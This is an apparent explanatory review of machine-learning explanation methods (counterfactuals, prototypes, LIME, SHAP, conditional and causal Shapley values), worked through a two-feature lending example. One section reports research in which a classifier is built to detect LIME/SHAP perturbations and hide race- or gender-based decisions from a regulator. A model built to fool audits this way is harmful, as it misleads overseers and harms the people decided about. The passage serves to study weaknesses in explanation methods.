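# Counterfactuals, Prototypes and Criticisms as Alternatives to Perturbation-Based Attribution in Machine Learning

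## Three ways to explain a model's output

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that tries to make the outputs of trained models understandable to people. A trained model is a function that takes a list of features describing a case, such as a loan applicant's income, savings and age, and computes an output, such as a credit score. Training sets the numbers inside the function so that its outputs fit a collection of past cases. Modern systems can have millions of these numbers. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) considered it extremely challenging to convey them to laypeople in a way that lets them reason about the system's behaviour. Many methods therefore use the model's inputs and outputs, or the data, rather than its internal workings.

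Perturbation-based attribution methods, such as LIME and SHAP, alter or remove features, record how the output changes, and give each feature a score for its share of the change. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would have received a different output. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her loan because her income was £30,000, and that she would have got the loan if her income had been £45,000. Prototype-and-criticism methods return real data points. A prototype represents many other points, and a criticism comes from a region that the prototypes represent poorly.

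Attributions and counterfactuals usually explain a single output. Nearly all work on counterfactuals is "local" in this sense, according to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026). Prototypes usually summarise a whole data set or a class within it. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, report that most methods select prototypes without relying on the model, so the prototypes may reveal more about the data than about how the model uses it.

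### Two lending models that agree on the data

Suppose a lender records two features for every applicant, income x1 and savings x2, and standardises both to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a value of 2 is two standard deviations above the average. People with high incomes tend to have high savings, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. The data distribution is the overall pattern of inputs that the training data came from, including this correlation.

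The lender has two candidate models. Model F computes the score x1 + x2, and model G computes 2·x1, which ignores savings. Under either model, the lender approves anyone who scores 1 or more. The two scores correlate at about 0.97 and are equal exactly when x1 = x2. An applicant at (0, 0) scores 0 on both models, so the lender refuses her. A customer at (2, 2) scores 4 on both and has a loan. If the features follow a bivariate normal distribution, each model approves about 30% of applicants, and a lender who looked only at past cases would have trouble telling F from G.

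The models give different scores away from those cases. For example, a person at (2, −2) has a high income and very low savings. Neither value is very unusual on its own, but people with an income of 2 have average savings of 1.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.44, so her savings are almost nine standard deviations below the average for her income. F gives her 0 and G gives her 4. She is an off-distribution input, one that would almost never occur under the data distribution, so both scores are extrapolations. No past applicant resembles her, so we cannot tell from the data which score is better.

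The three families give different kinds of answer about the applicant and the customer. An attribution method that compares the two would assign half of the four-point gap in their scores to income and half to savings under F, and all of it to income under G. A counterfactual method would show the applicant the nearest point that would be approved, which in straight-line distance is (0.5, 0.5) under F and (0.5, 0) under G. A prototype-and-criticism method would select real people from the lender's files, perhaps one near (0, 0) and one near (2, 2) as typical, and someone with an average income and unusually large savings as a misfit. It would usually select the same people whichever model the lender had chosen.

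### Fact and foil

Which of these answers is useful depends on what the person wanted to know. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things. One of his main findings is that people ask why an event happened instead of something else. Their question has the form "Why P rather than Q?" even when nobody mentions Q. Miller calls P, which occurred, the fact and Q, which did not, the foil, using the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms. A contrastive explanation answers a question of this form.

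Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" is good if the questioner expected her to leave it closed, but not if the questioner expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well.

Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. The drought explains why the famine happened that year rather than in other years, and the government's failure to build up food reserves explains why it happened in India rather than in other countries. Both are causes of the famine, but they answer different questions. Lipton requires an explanation to cite a difference between the two cases being contrasted. To explain why P rather than Q, according to his 1990 formulation, quoted in Miller's *Contrastive explanation* (2021), we have to name something that helped cause P and had no counterpart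 among the events leading up to not-Q. If Smith had untreated syphilis and Jones did not, Smith's infection explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis, a late complication of the disease. If Jones had syphilis too, Smith's infection is still a cause of his paresis, but it no longer explains the contrast.

A foil also makes the answer shorter. Lipton imagines a car owner who receives a complete account of what causes the car to belch black smoke. Many of those causes also make the car run normally, and removing one of them might only stop the engine. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. In a later paper, Miller applies the point to machine learning, using a classifier that labels a picture as a crow. A good attribution would highlight the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. Someone who asks why the label was "crow" instead of "magpie" already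 knows the picture shows a bird, and needs to know about the magpie's white colouring and larger wingspan. This is a fair criticism of scores that involve no comparison. It applies less to attribution methods that measure features against a chosen reference case, as in the comparison between customer and applicant above, although whoever runs the method picks the reference and may not pick the questioner's foil.

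Philosophers disagree about whether every explanation is contrastive. According to Miller, Van Bouwel and Weber hold that some questions concern a plain fact and arise from curiosity about how it fits into the world. In *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, Shan describes a dispute between those who hold that all scientific explanations are contrastive and those who hold that none genuinely is. Shan also describes a compatibilist view that the disagreement is only linguistic. For automated decisions, it is enough that people's questions are usually contrastive. A person who asks why a lender refused her has usually hoped for an approval, so approval is the likely foil.

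Knowing the foil still leaves many possible answers. Lipton argues that "Why P rather than not-P?" is a very indeterminate question because an event can fail to happen in many ways. A refused applicant, for example, could have been approved with many different inputs. Counterfactual methods narrow the question by looking for an approved input close to her own. Wachter and colleagues call this the "closest possible world", a term borrowed from the philosophy of possible worlds.

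The words "contrastive" and "counterfactual" are easy to confuse. Miller uses "foil" for an alternative outcome and "counterfactual" for an alternative state of the causes. In the loan example, the foil is approval and the counterfactual is an income of £45,000. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) similarly distinguishes explanations that explore small changes to an input from those that clarify how two outcomes differ, and notes that the distinction is less clear when a decision has only two possible outcomes. The distinction matters when there are more. Miller complained in 2021 that most systems built to answer "why not?" questions returned a counterfactual without explicitly using the difference between fact and foil.

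Prototypes with criticisms are contrastive only in a looser sense. They show typical and atypical real examples side by side, and nobody has to specify a fact or a foil. The model may give a prototype and a criticism the same output. The closest equivalent in the philosophical literature is what Miller calls a bi-factual question, "Why P but Q?", where both events happened, in different situations. He cites Wang and colleagues (2019), who studied clinicians using AI-driven diagnosis in intensive care. Some of the clinicians wanted to see past patients who had presented in a similar way but had not necessarily received the same diagnosis. A prototype-and-criticism method would not reliably meet that request, because it chooses examples to cover the data set rather than to resemble the current patient.

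### What makes a changed input a good explanation

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned score p′ if those variables had had different values and all others had stayed the same. Because the statement describes only the model, it requires no knowledge of how variables such as income and savings affect each other in the world. It therefore does not guarantee that a person could change one without changing the other.

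Many changed inputs fit this definition, so later work has added criteria for choosing among them. The paper on *counterfactuals* (2023), a software package for the R programming language, lists four:

- **Validity**: the changed input really receives the desired output.
- **Proximity**: it is close to the original input, by some measure of distance.
- **Sparsity**: it differs from the original in only a few features.
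- **Plausibility**: it is realistic, in the sense of lying close to the data.

Under model F, the refused applicant at (0, 0) has a valid counterfactual at (0.5, 0.5), where the score is exactly 1. A nearer point such as (0.4, 0.4) scores 0.8, so she would still be refused. Proximity and validity generally conflict in this way because a model tends to give similar outputs to similar inputs.

The point (1, 0) is also valid. It changes only income, so it is sparser than (0.5, 0.5), but it is farther from the applicant, at a straight-line distance of 1 instead of about 0.71. The better explanation depends on what "close" means, and *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* treats this as the main distinction between existing proposals. Some minimise the set of features that change, while others accept changes to many features as long as the total shift is small. The ranking can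 also change with the distance used, since the two points tie at 1 under Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute changes in each feature. *NICE* (2021), which presents an algorithm for finding counterfactuals, treats sparsity as a special case of proximity because a count of the changed features is itself a distance, called L0. It argues for keeping that count low so that people can still follow the explanation when the data have many features.

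Wachter and colleagues thought that several diverse counterfactuals would often help more than the single closest one, because a person may be able to change one variable but not another, and a distance formula does not contain that information.

A counterfactual can be valid, close to the original input and sparse, yet have values that no real person would have. The *NICE* paper gives the example of a counterfactual that changes only one feature, but requires a loan applicant to wait until she is 140 years old. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review of the field, makes the same point about combinations of features. A counterfactual would be hard to trust if it combined values in a way quite unlike the classifier's training data, so it should respect the correlations in the data as well as the range of each feature. In the lending example,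 (0.5, 0.5) does so. The sparser point (1, 0) does so less well, because people with an income of 1 have average savings of 0.9, and savings of 0 are about two standard deviations below that, so such people are uncommon.

A plausible counterfactual must also be likely under the data distribution, so the search for one needs a way to judge what is likely. Poché and colleagues avoid that problem by restricting their survey to examples drawn from the training data, which are plausible by definition. A counterfactual method can meet this restriction by returning the closest training example to which the model gives a different output, but that example is usually farther from the input than a counterfactual found without the restriction. If the customer at (2, 2) were the only approved person in the lender's files, she would be the refused applicant's counterfactual, even though she is four times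 as far away as (0.5, 0.5).

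## How perturbation-based attributions leave the data distribution

Perturbation-based attributions depend on the model's output when some input features are removed. Most models need a value for every feature, so the removed values have to be replaced, and the replacements may not fit the remaining features. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP use different replacement values, but all three can produce inputs outside the data distribution.

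### Occlusion and LIME

Occlusion is the simplest of the three. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier was locating the object in a picture or relying on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the classifier's output at each position. A region gets a high score if the output falls sharply when the square covers it. But a photograph of a dog with a grey square over its head is unusual, and the classifier may be reacting to the square as well as to the missing head. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that uses a patch of random pixels, which is also unusual in a photograph.

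Occlusion also underrates redundant regions. If either of two regions is enough for the label, covering only one barely changes the output, so both get low scores. LIME and SHAP avoid this by removing many features together, which can make the perturbed inputs even less like real ones.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME fits a simple model to the behaviour of the complex one around a single input. For a piece of text, it works as follows:

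1. **Sample.** Represent the text as a list of ones, one for each word in it, and make many copies in which randomly chosen ones become zeros. A zero stands for a deleted word.
2. **Query.** Run the model on each altered text and record the output.
3. **Weight.** Give each altered text a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
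4. **Fit.** Find the linear model, with at most K non-zero coefficients, that has the smallest weighted squared error against the recorded outputs. Its coefficients are the scores.

For images, LIME greys out patches of similar neighbouring pixels instead of deleting words. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one by a large image network took about ten minutes.

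For numerical tables, LIME's samples can come from adding independent random noise to every feature, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) did in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. If we do this for the refused loan applicant at (0, 0), with noise of standard deviation 1, about 53% of the samples have a gap of more than 0.89 between income and savings. Fewer than 5% of real people have such a gap, because the two features have a correlation of 0.9. LIME's weights solve this only if the kernel width σ is small, because even samples close to the applicant can be unrealistic. The point (0.7, −0.7) is less than one unit from the applicant, but fewer than one person in 500 has a gap that large.

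### SHAP and its unstated foil

SHAP borrows a solution from game theory to the problem of dividing a team's winnings among players who earned them together. The features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, score each feature by its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over every order in which the features could have joined the team. For feature i out of n features, this is

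φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. The term v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, so the second bracket is what i adds to S. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee showed that, for a fixed v, this is the only additive scoring rule that meets three conditions. The scores and a base value must add up to the model's output. A missing feature must score zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every set of other features, its score must not fall.

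The result doesn't settle what v should be. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the model's average output over cases that share the input's values for the features in S. This is hard to compute, so they approximated it by assuming that the features are independent. In practice, this means keeping those values, filling in the others from background data, and averaging the outputs. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so a version called Kernel SHAP estimates the scores with a regression like LIME's but with different weights. LIME gives less weight to altered inputs that are far from the original, while Kernel SHAP gives the same weight to an input that keeps only one original feature as to an input that replaces only one.

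SHAP scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the background data, so the background data is an unstated foil. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out that we can't ask how responsible each feature is for an output until we specify what the input would be instead.

For a linear model with independent fillers, a feature's SHAP score is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its background average. If the background is the whole population, the refused applicant is exactly average on both features, so SHAP gives her (0, 0) under either model. These scores correctly reflect that her model score of 0 equals the population average, but they don't explain why the lender refused her rather than approving her.

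The background can also produce unequal scores for features that the model treats identically. Janzing and colleagues discuss an example from *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019), in which a model adds two independent features that are each either 1 or 2. The input is (2, 2). If 90% of the background has a 2 for the first feature but only 10% has a 2 for the second, the scores are 0.1 and 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues think it is reasonable, because the rarer value moves the output further from its average. This seems right if the foil is the average.

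### What SHAP does with the two lending models

To better address the applicant's question, we can use the approved customer at (2, 2) as the background. SHAP then evaluates the model on the applicant, the customer, and two hybrids that take one feature from each.

| Income from | Savings from | Input | Output of F (x1 + x2) | Output of G (2·x1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| customer | customer | (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
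| applicant | customer | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| customer | applicant | (2, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| applicant | applicant | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

We can switch from the customer's values to the applicant's in only two orders, income first or savings first. Under F, switching income first changes the output from 4 to 2, and switching it second changes the output from 2 to 0. Income's score is therefore ½[(2 − 4) + (0 − 2)] = −2, and savings also gets −2. Under G, switching income changes the output from 4 to 0 in either order, so income gets ½[(0 − 4) + (0 − 4)] = −4. Savings gets ½[(4 − 4) + (0 − 0)] = 0.

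F and G agree about both real people, so the difference between (−2, −2) and (−4, 0) comes entirely from the hybrids. In a bivariate normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, each hybrid has about 4,500 times lower density than the customer. The density at a point is proportional to exp(−Q/2), where Q = (x1² − 1.8·x1·x2 + x2²)/0.19. Q is 0.8/0.19, or about 4.2, for the customer, at (2, 2), and 4/0.19, or about 21.1, for either hybrid, so the ratio of the densities is exp(8.42).

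A larger background would still produce hybrids. If we keep the customer's income of 2 and draw savings from the whole population, only about 17% of the resulting inputs have savings in the range that covers 95% of people with her income.

SHAP has described both formulas correctly here, but its scores depend on a region where the lender has almost no data.

The same gap in the data makes deception possible. A third model could compute 2·x1 for realistic inputs and 2·x2 for everything else. Income alone would then determine its decision on every ordinary application. But its output would be 4 at (0, 2) and 0 at (2, 0), so SHAP would attribute 0 to income and −4 to savings.

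### Evidence that the problem occurs in practice

Akhavan Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, tested whether LIME's samples resemble real data. They used a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism", and generated LIME explanations for all 717 posts in the test set. For each post, they compared LIME's altered versions with the most similar real posts in the training data, using a statistical test for whether two samples come from the same distribution. The test found a difference for 417 posts with a sample size of 2, for 710 with a sample size of 10, and for all 717 with 20 or more. The classifier's outputs on the real and altered posts also differed, for 515 posts at a sample size of 20 and for all of them at 200. For 188 ImageNet photographs, they compared the altered versions with a random sample of images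 from the predicted class, because finding each photograph's nearest neighbours would have taken too much computation. Both the inputs and the outputs differed for every photograph.

The tests are good evidence that LIME's samples are off-distribution, but weaker evidence that this spoils the explanations. A post with many of its words missing is unlike a normal post, and with a large enough sample a test will detect even a harmless difference. Deleting an important word should also change the classifier's output. Akhavan Rahnama and Boström found that LIME's linear model often fitted the classifier poorly, but larger shifts were associated with a worse fit only in some cases.

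Slack and colleagues showed that someone could exploit the difference deliberately. They imagined a company that wants to use a discriminatory classifier and has to let a regulator query it. The company builds a classifier with three parts:

- a biased model, which makes its decision from race or gender alone
- an innocuous model, which uses a feature unrelated to race or gender
- a detector, which sends inputs that look real to the biased model and all others to the innocuous one.

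Slack and colleagues trained the detector, a random forest, to tell real records from copies perturbed in the way LIME or SHAP would perturb them. They tried this on 6,172 criminal defendants from the COMPAS data set, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. They report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important for any test case. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up, reports that the attack on the COMPAS data moved LIME's importance to the unrelated feature 100% of the time. The disguised classifier still made the same predictions as the openly biased one.

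A reassuring LIME or SHAP explanation is therefore poor evidence when the model's owner has a reason to cheat. Slack and colleagues built their models to deceive and knew how the explanation method would perturb the data, so their result doesn't show that ordinary models hide their biases. The 2021 paper shows that several counterfactual methods can also be manipulated by exploiting the way they search.

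Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that there is a problem even when everyone is honest. They begin with a single trained model, where they think replacing the features unambiguously causes the change in output. They therefore reject the common objection that we can't tell whether a drop in the model's confidence comes from the loss of information or from the strangeness of the altered input.

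Hase and colleagues' own objection is that people expect a feature's score to reflect what the model learned from data about that feature. But the model's output on off-distribution inputs depends partly on its random initial weights and on choices its designers made for other reasons. They give the example of a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. If an attribution method removes a word by substituting a special placeholder, it compares the model's output for the word with its output for the placeholder alone. The placeholder never appeared in the training examples, so the model can't have learned that output from them. The same word could therefore get different scores from two equally accurate models for reasons unrelated to the word.

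Their remedy is to train the model on altered inputs too. For every example in a batch, they added a copy with the same label and between 50% and 95% of the words removed. Accuracy fell by an average of only 0.7 percentage points over six data sets, and the models became much more robust to missing words. This is a practical solution for a developer who is willing to retrain the model, but it doesn't help an outsider who wants to explain the model that a lender already has.

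Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, propose a fix for image classifiers that doesn't change the original model. They give each altered image an "inlier score" between 0 and 1 for how well it matches the training data, and multiply the classifier's output by that score before calculating the attribution. They prefer this to having a generative model fill the gap with realistic content, because that is slow and an image that looks plausible to people may still be off-distribution. One drawback of multiplying is that a low result can mean either that the classifier's confidence was low or that the image was unlike the training data, and the final attribution combines the two.

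These results are now five to seven years old, but later work has not made them obsolete. *SHLIME* (2025) still addresses the attack by Slack and colleagues. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every attribution method makes assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Off-distribution inputs may explain some of that disagreement, but the methods also differ in their reference points and in what they measure. Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who publishes an attribution also report the choices behind it, including the reference and how features were removed. With such a report, the refused applicant would have known that her scores of (0, 0) came from a comparison with the average person.

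### Filling the gaps from the data distribution

The direct reply to these criticisms is to use realistic fillers. If we know only that a customer's income is 2, we can draw her savings from people with an income of 2 instead of from everyone. This gives conditional Shapley values, also called on-manifold Shapley values, which match Lundberg and Lee's original definition. Marginal Shapley values come from drawing the missing features without regard to the known ones. Conditional values depend only on the model's outputs for realistic inputs, so changing its outputs elsewhere doesn't affect them.

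One drawback of conditional methods is that they require estimating how the missing features depend on the known ones, for every possible set of known features. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, discuss a proposal to train a second model to do this, but consider that model even harder to train than the one being explained.

The other drawback of conditional values is that they can be nonzero for a feature that the model ignores. Janzing and colleagues prove this with a model that returns its first feature, on data where both features are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), the conditional values are ¼ for each feature, while the marginal values are ½ for the first feature and 0 for the second.

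The same thing happens in the lending example when we explain model G, which ignores savings, for the customer at (2, 2), with the population as the background. People with savings of 2 have an average income of 1.8, so their average output under G is 3.6. Learning her savings first moves the expected output from 0 to 3.6, so savings gets ½[(3.6 − 0) + (4 − 4)] = 1.8. Income gets ½[(4 − 0) + (4 − 3.6)] = 2.2. The conditional values for F are (2, 2). The explanations of F and G are now almost the same, and someone who saw only (2.2, 1.8) would not guess that G ignores savings.

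### True to the model or true to the data

People often describe this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data. Marginal values are true to the model in that they give a score of zero to any feature the formula never uses. Unrealistic inputs don't affect conditional values, which are true to the data in that sense. Sarpong and Commey note that the two ways of filling in features agree only when the features are independent, so we have to choose when features are correlated.

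Janzing and colleagues defend marginal values on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's real income from the income that somebody types into the model. Real income and savings have common causes, so we can learn something about one from the other, but typing in a different income doesn't change the savings entered. To find out how the model's inputs cause its output, we should change some of them and leave the others as they would have been anyway, which is what marginal values do. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation was better than the definition it was meant to approximate, and attempts to improve SHAP with conditional fillers are a mistake.

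I find this persuasive as an account of what the formula does, and it gives a good reason to ask off-distribution questions on purpose.

Suppose an auditor needs to know whether a lender's model uses race, and race is correlated with postcode. Under conditional values, race can get a high score even if the model uses only postcode. To separate the two, the auditor has to change one without the other, however rare the resulting combination is.

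Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of what we can learn from such questions. Their newsgroup classifier was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion or atheism. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A post without its usual header would have been unusual in that data set, but deleting header words showed that the classifier would probably fail on text from other sources. In the lending example, F and G would start to disagree about real applicants if a recession wiped out the savings of people with high incomes, and the hybrids let the lender see this in advance.

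Taufiq and colleagues accept the causal argument but object to its consequences. They describe a model that matches the true function on every realistic input but differs from it elsewhere. The model has zero test error, yet its marginal Shapley values could be very different from those of the true function. Anyone who used these values to learn about the world would be misled by the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

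Their compromise, ManifoldShap, fills in the missing features independently of the known ones, then discards any input outside a chosen region of realistic data. They contrast it with an earlier proposal by Yeh and colleagues, which multiplies the model's output by the density of the data. If the features are two independent standard normals and the model is exp(x1²/2), this product depends only on x2. The earlier method therefore gives x1 a score of zero and attributes everything to x2, even though the model uses only x1.

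ManifoldShap avoids that result, but it can't fully separate correlated features either. Suppose the realistic region for the lending data is the ellipse that contains 95% of people. For someone with savings of 2, only incomes between about 1.2 and 2.4 fall inside the ellipse, and their average is about 1.6. Under G, savings therefore gets a score of 1.6, only slightly below the conditional value of 1.8.

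Another approach, which Taufiq and colleagues attribute to Heskes and colleagues, follows the causal relations between the real features. If higher income causes higher savings but not the reverse, setting income to 2 raises expected savings to 1.8, while setting savings to 2 leaves expected income at 0. This gives sensible results if the causal assumptions are right, but the lender may not know whether they are. The approach also brings back unlikely inputs, such as people with average incomes and savings of 2. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring the importance of several features together requires causal context.

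The four approaches give the following scores for income and savings when we explain the customer at (2, 2) against the population average:

| Filler for the missing feature | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone's value (marginal) | (2, 2) | (4, 0) |
| Values from people who share the known feature (conditional) | (2, 2) | (2.2, 1.8) |
| Anyone's value, within the 95% ellipse (ManifoldShap) | (2, 2) | (2.4, 1.6) |
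| Values that follow from income causing savings (causal) | (2.9, 1.1) | (4, 0) |

All of these pairs are calculated correctly and add up to the customer's score of 4. The marginal values suit a lender who wants to know which formula the model has learned, though they rest partly on extrapolation. For finding out which facts about a typical applicant predict the model's output, the conditional values are better, but a high conditional value does not show that the model uses the feature.

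## How a counterfactual is found

Training a model means adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the data. Wachter and colleagues find counterfactuals with the same kind of optimisation, but they hold the weights fixed and adjust the input. For an original input x, a model f and a desired output y′, they look for the changed input x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is the prediction loss, which is zero when the model gives x′ exactly the desired output. The second part is the distance from x to x′. The number λ sets the weight of the prediction loss relative to the distance.

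We can see the effect of λ with the refused applicant at (0, 0). Model F computes x1 + x2, and she needs a score of 1. Let d be the squared straight-line distance, x1² + x2². F weights the two features equally, so the best x′ gives both the same value, a, and the objective becomes λ(2a − 1)² + 2a². Its derivative is zero when a = λ/(2λ + 1).

| λ | Value of each feature | Score under F | Decision |
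|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | refused |
| 10 | 0.476 | 0.952 | refused |
| 100 | 0.498 | 0.995 | refused |

When λ is small, the optimal solution falls well short of approval, because moving closer would increase the distance penalty more than it would reduce the error penalty. As λ grows, the solution approaches the valid counterfactual at (0.5, 0.5), but no finite λ reaches it. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to the target. With a strict cut-off, an output that close can still be a refusal, so it helps to set the target slightly above the cut-off. A target of 1.05 gives exactly (0.5, 0.5) at λ = 10. Starting with a very large λ would be risky because distance would hardly count, and the search could settle on an approved point far from the applicant.

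There is no simple formula for finding a neural network's counterfactuals, so Wachter and colleagues use Adam, a standard algorithm for training networks, which uses the gradient to reduce the objective in small steps. Adam can get stuck in a local minimum, where no small step helps but a better solution exists elsewhere, so they run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as additional counterfactuals.

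### How the distance affects the answer

Wachter and colleagues use a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades to show why the distance matters. The network's inputs are grade-point average (GPA), entrance-exam score and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average predicted grade.

The first distance measure was squared distance in the original units. For a white student with a GPA of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, the closest counterfactual had a race code of 0.9, which is meaningless. Restricting race to 0 or 1 changed the counterfactual to a GPA of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. GPAs have a much narrower range than exam scores, so the measure counted an absurdly large change in GPA as small. Scaling the changes by each feature's standard deviation gave the same student a counterfactual with a GPA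 of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1.

The distance they recommend as a first choice is

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where the sum runs over the features. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k. To calculate it, we take every person's distance from the median of that feature, then find the median of those distances. This makes a change cheaper in a feature that varies a lot between people, and a few extreme values affect it less than they would affect a standard deviation. It does need a substitute for any feature on which more than half of people have the same value, because the MAD is then zero. Many yes/no features are like this.

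Minimizing the sum of absolute changes also tends to produce sparse counterfactuals, which change few features. Suppose a lender's model gave income slightly more weight and computed 1.2·x1 + x2. The smallest total change that reaches a score of 1 would be to income alone, giving (0.83, 0). Minimizing squared distance would change both features, giving about (0.49, 0.41). Under F, the weights are equal, so all splits of a one-unit increase tie, including (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). Dividing by the MAD doesn't break the tie, because income and savings have the same spread.

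### Several answers, no gradients, and missing features

The random restarts may return the same counterfactual several times. DiCE, which *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) introduced, searches for a whole set at once and rewards the set for being varied. For k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ, it minimises

(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y′) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · diversity(c₁, …, cₖ)

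Here λ₁ multiplies the distance, so raising it has the opposite effect from raising Wachter's λ. Diversity is the determinant of a matrix of the similarities between each pair of counterfactuals. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) also uses this measure. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) notes that the average distance between pairs can also measure diversity.

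If we define the similarity of two counterfactuals as 1/(1 + D), where D is the distance between them, the determinant for a pair is 1 − 1/(1 + D)². Two identical counterfactuals score 0. Under F, the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) has a Manhattan distance of 2 and scores 0.89. All the splits are equally far from the applicant, so this pair is chosen because it has the highest diversity score. She learns that either more income or more savings would be enough. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) calls DiCE the "de-facto standard" for generating such sets, though the paper's own algorithm did better than DiCE on most of its tests of whether similar inputs get similar explanations.

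Following a gradient only works if the model has a useful one. A random forest's output is a series of flat steps, so a tiny change to the input usually changes nothing and the gradient is zero. Evolutionary search needs only the model's outputs. It starts with a population of changed inputs, runs the model on them and keeps the best. It then combines and randomly alters these to make the next generation, and repeats the process. In the version that Dandl and colleagues published in 2020, the search has several separate objectives rather than one weighted sum, and it returns the candidates that no other candidate beats on every objective. Both (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) could be returned, because the first is closer and the second is sparser. The user then chooses between them instead of setting the trade-off in advance with λ. The search typically needs many runs of the model.

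The Contrastive Explanation Method, which Dhurandhar and colleagues introduced in 2018, changes the question as well as the search. It looks for two things:

- a **pertinent positive**, the smallest part of the input that is enough by itself to produce the current output
- a **pertinent negative**, the smallest addition to the input that would change the output.

Suppose a classifier labels a handwritten digit as a 3. The pertinent positive might be a few of the curved strokes. The pertinent negative might be the blank space on the left, since filling it with ink would make the digit an 8. The pertinent negative is a counterfactual that only adds ink, while the pertinent positive explains the label 3 without changing it.

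Both depend on what it means for a feature to be absent. A blank background is a natural choice for handwriting, but income has no obvious equivalent. If we treat the population average of 0 as "absent", the approved customer's income is enough for approval by itself under F, because (2, 0) scores 2. But (2, 0) is one of the unrealistic hybrids that SHAP used when comparing her with the applicant. Pertinent positives can therefore rely on unrealistic inputs, just as perturbation-based attributions can.

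### Different definitions, different answers

These methods search differently, but most make the same kind of claim. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* distinguishes five kinds and illustrates them with a classifier that recommends where to take a friend. The output is the beach on any hot day. It is the mountain if the day is mild and she likes climbing, or if it is freezing and she likes skiing. Otherwise it is the cinema.

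Suppose it is freezing and the friend likes reading, so the classifier chooses the cinema. Three definitions of a counterfactual then give three different answers, considering changes to one feature at a time:

| Type of reason | What it has to guarantee | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Replacing this present value with any other would change the destination | none |
| Sceptical sufficient | This new value would rule out the cinema, whatever the other feature was | hot |
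| Credulous sufficient | This new value would change the destination if the other feature stayed the same | hot, or skiing |

There is no necessary reason because either a mild day or a love of climbing would still lead to the cinema. Skiing is only a credulous reason because it leads to the mountain on a freezing day but to the cinema on a mild one. The other two types are global, which means they explain a whole class rather than one case. For example, the classifier never chooses the beach unless it is hot.

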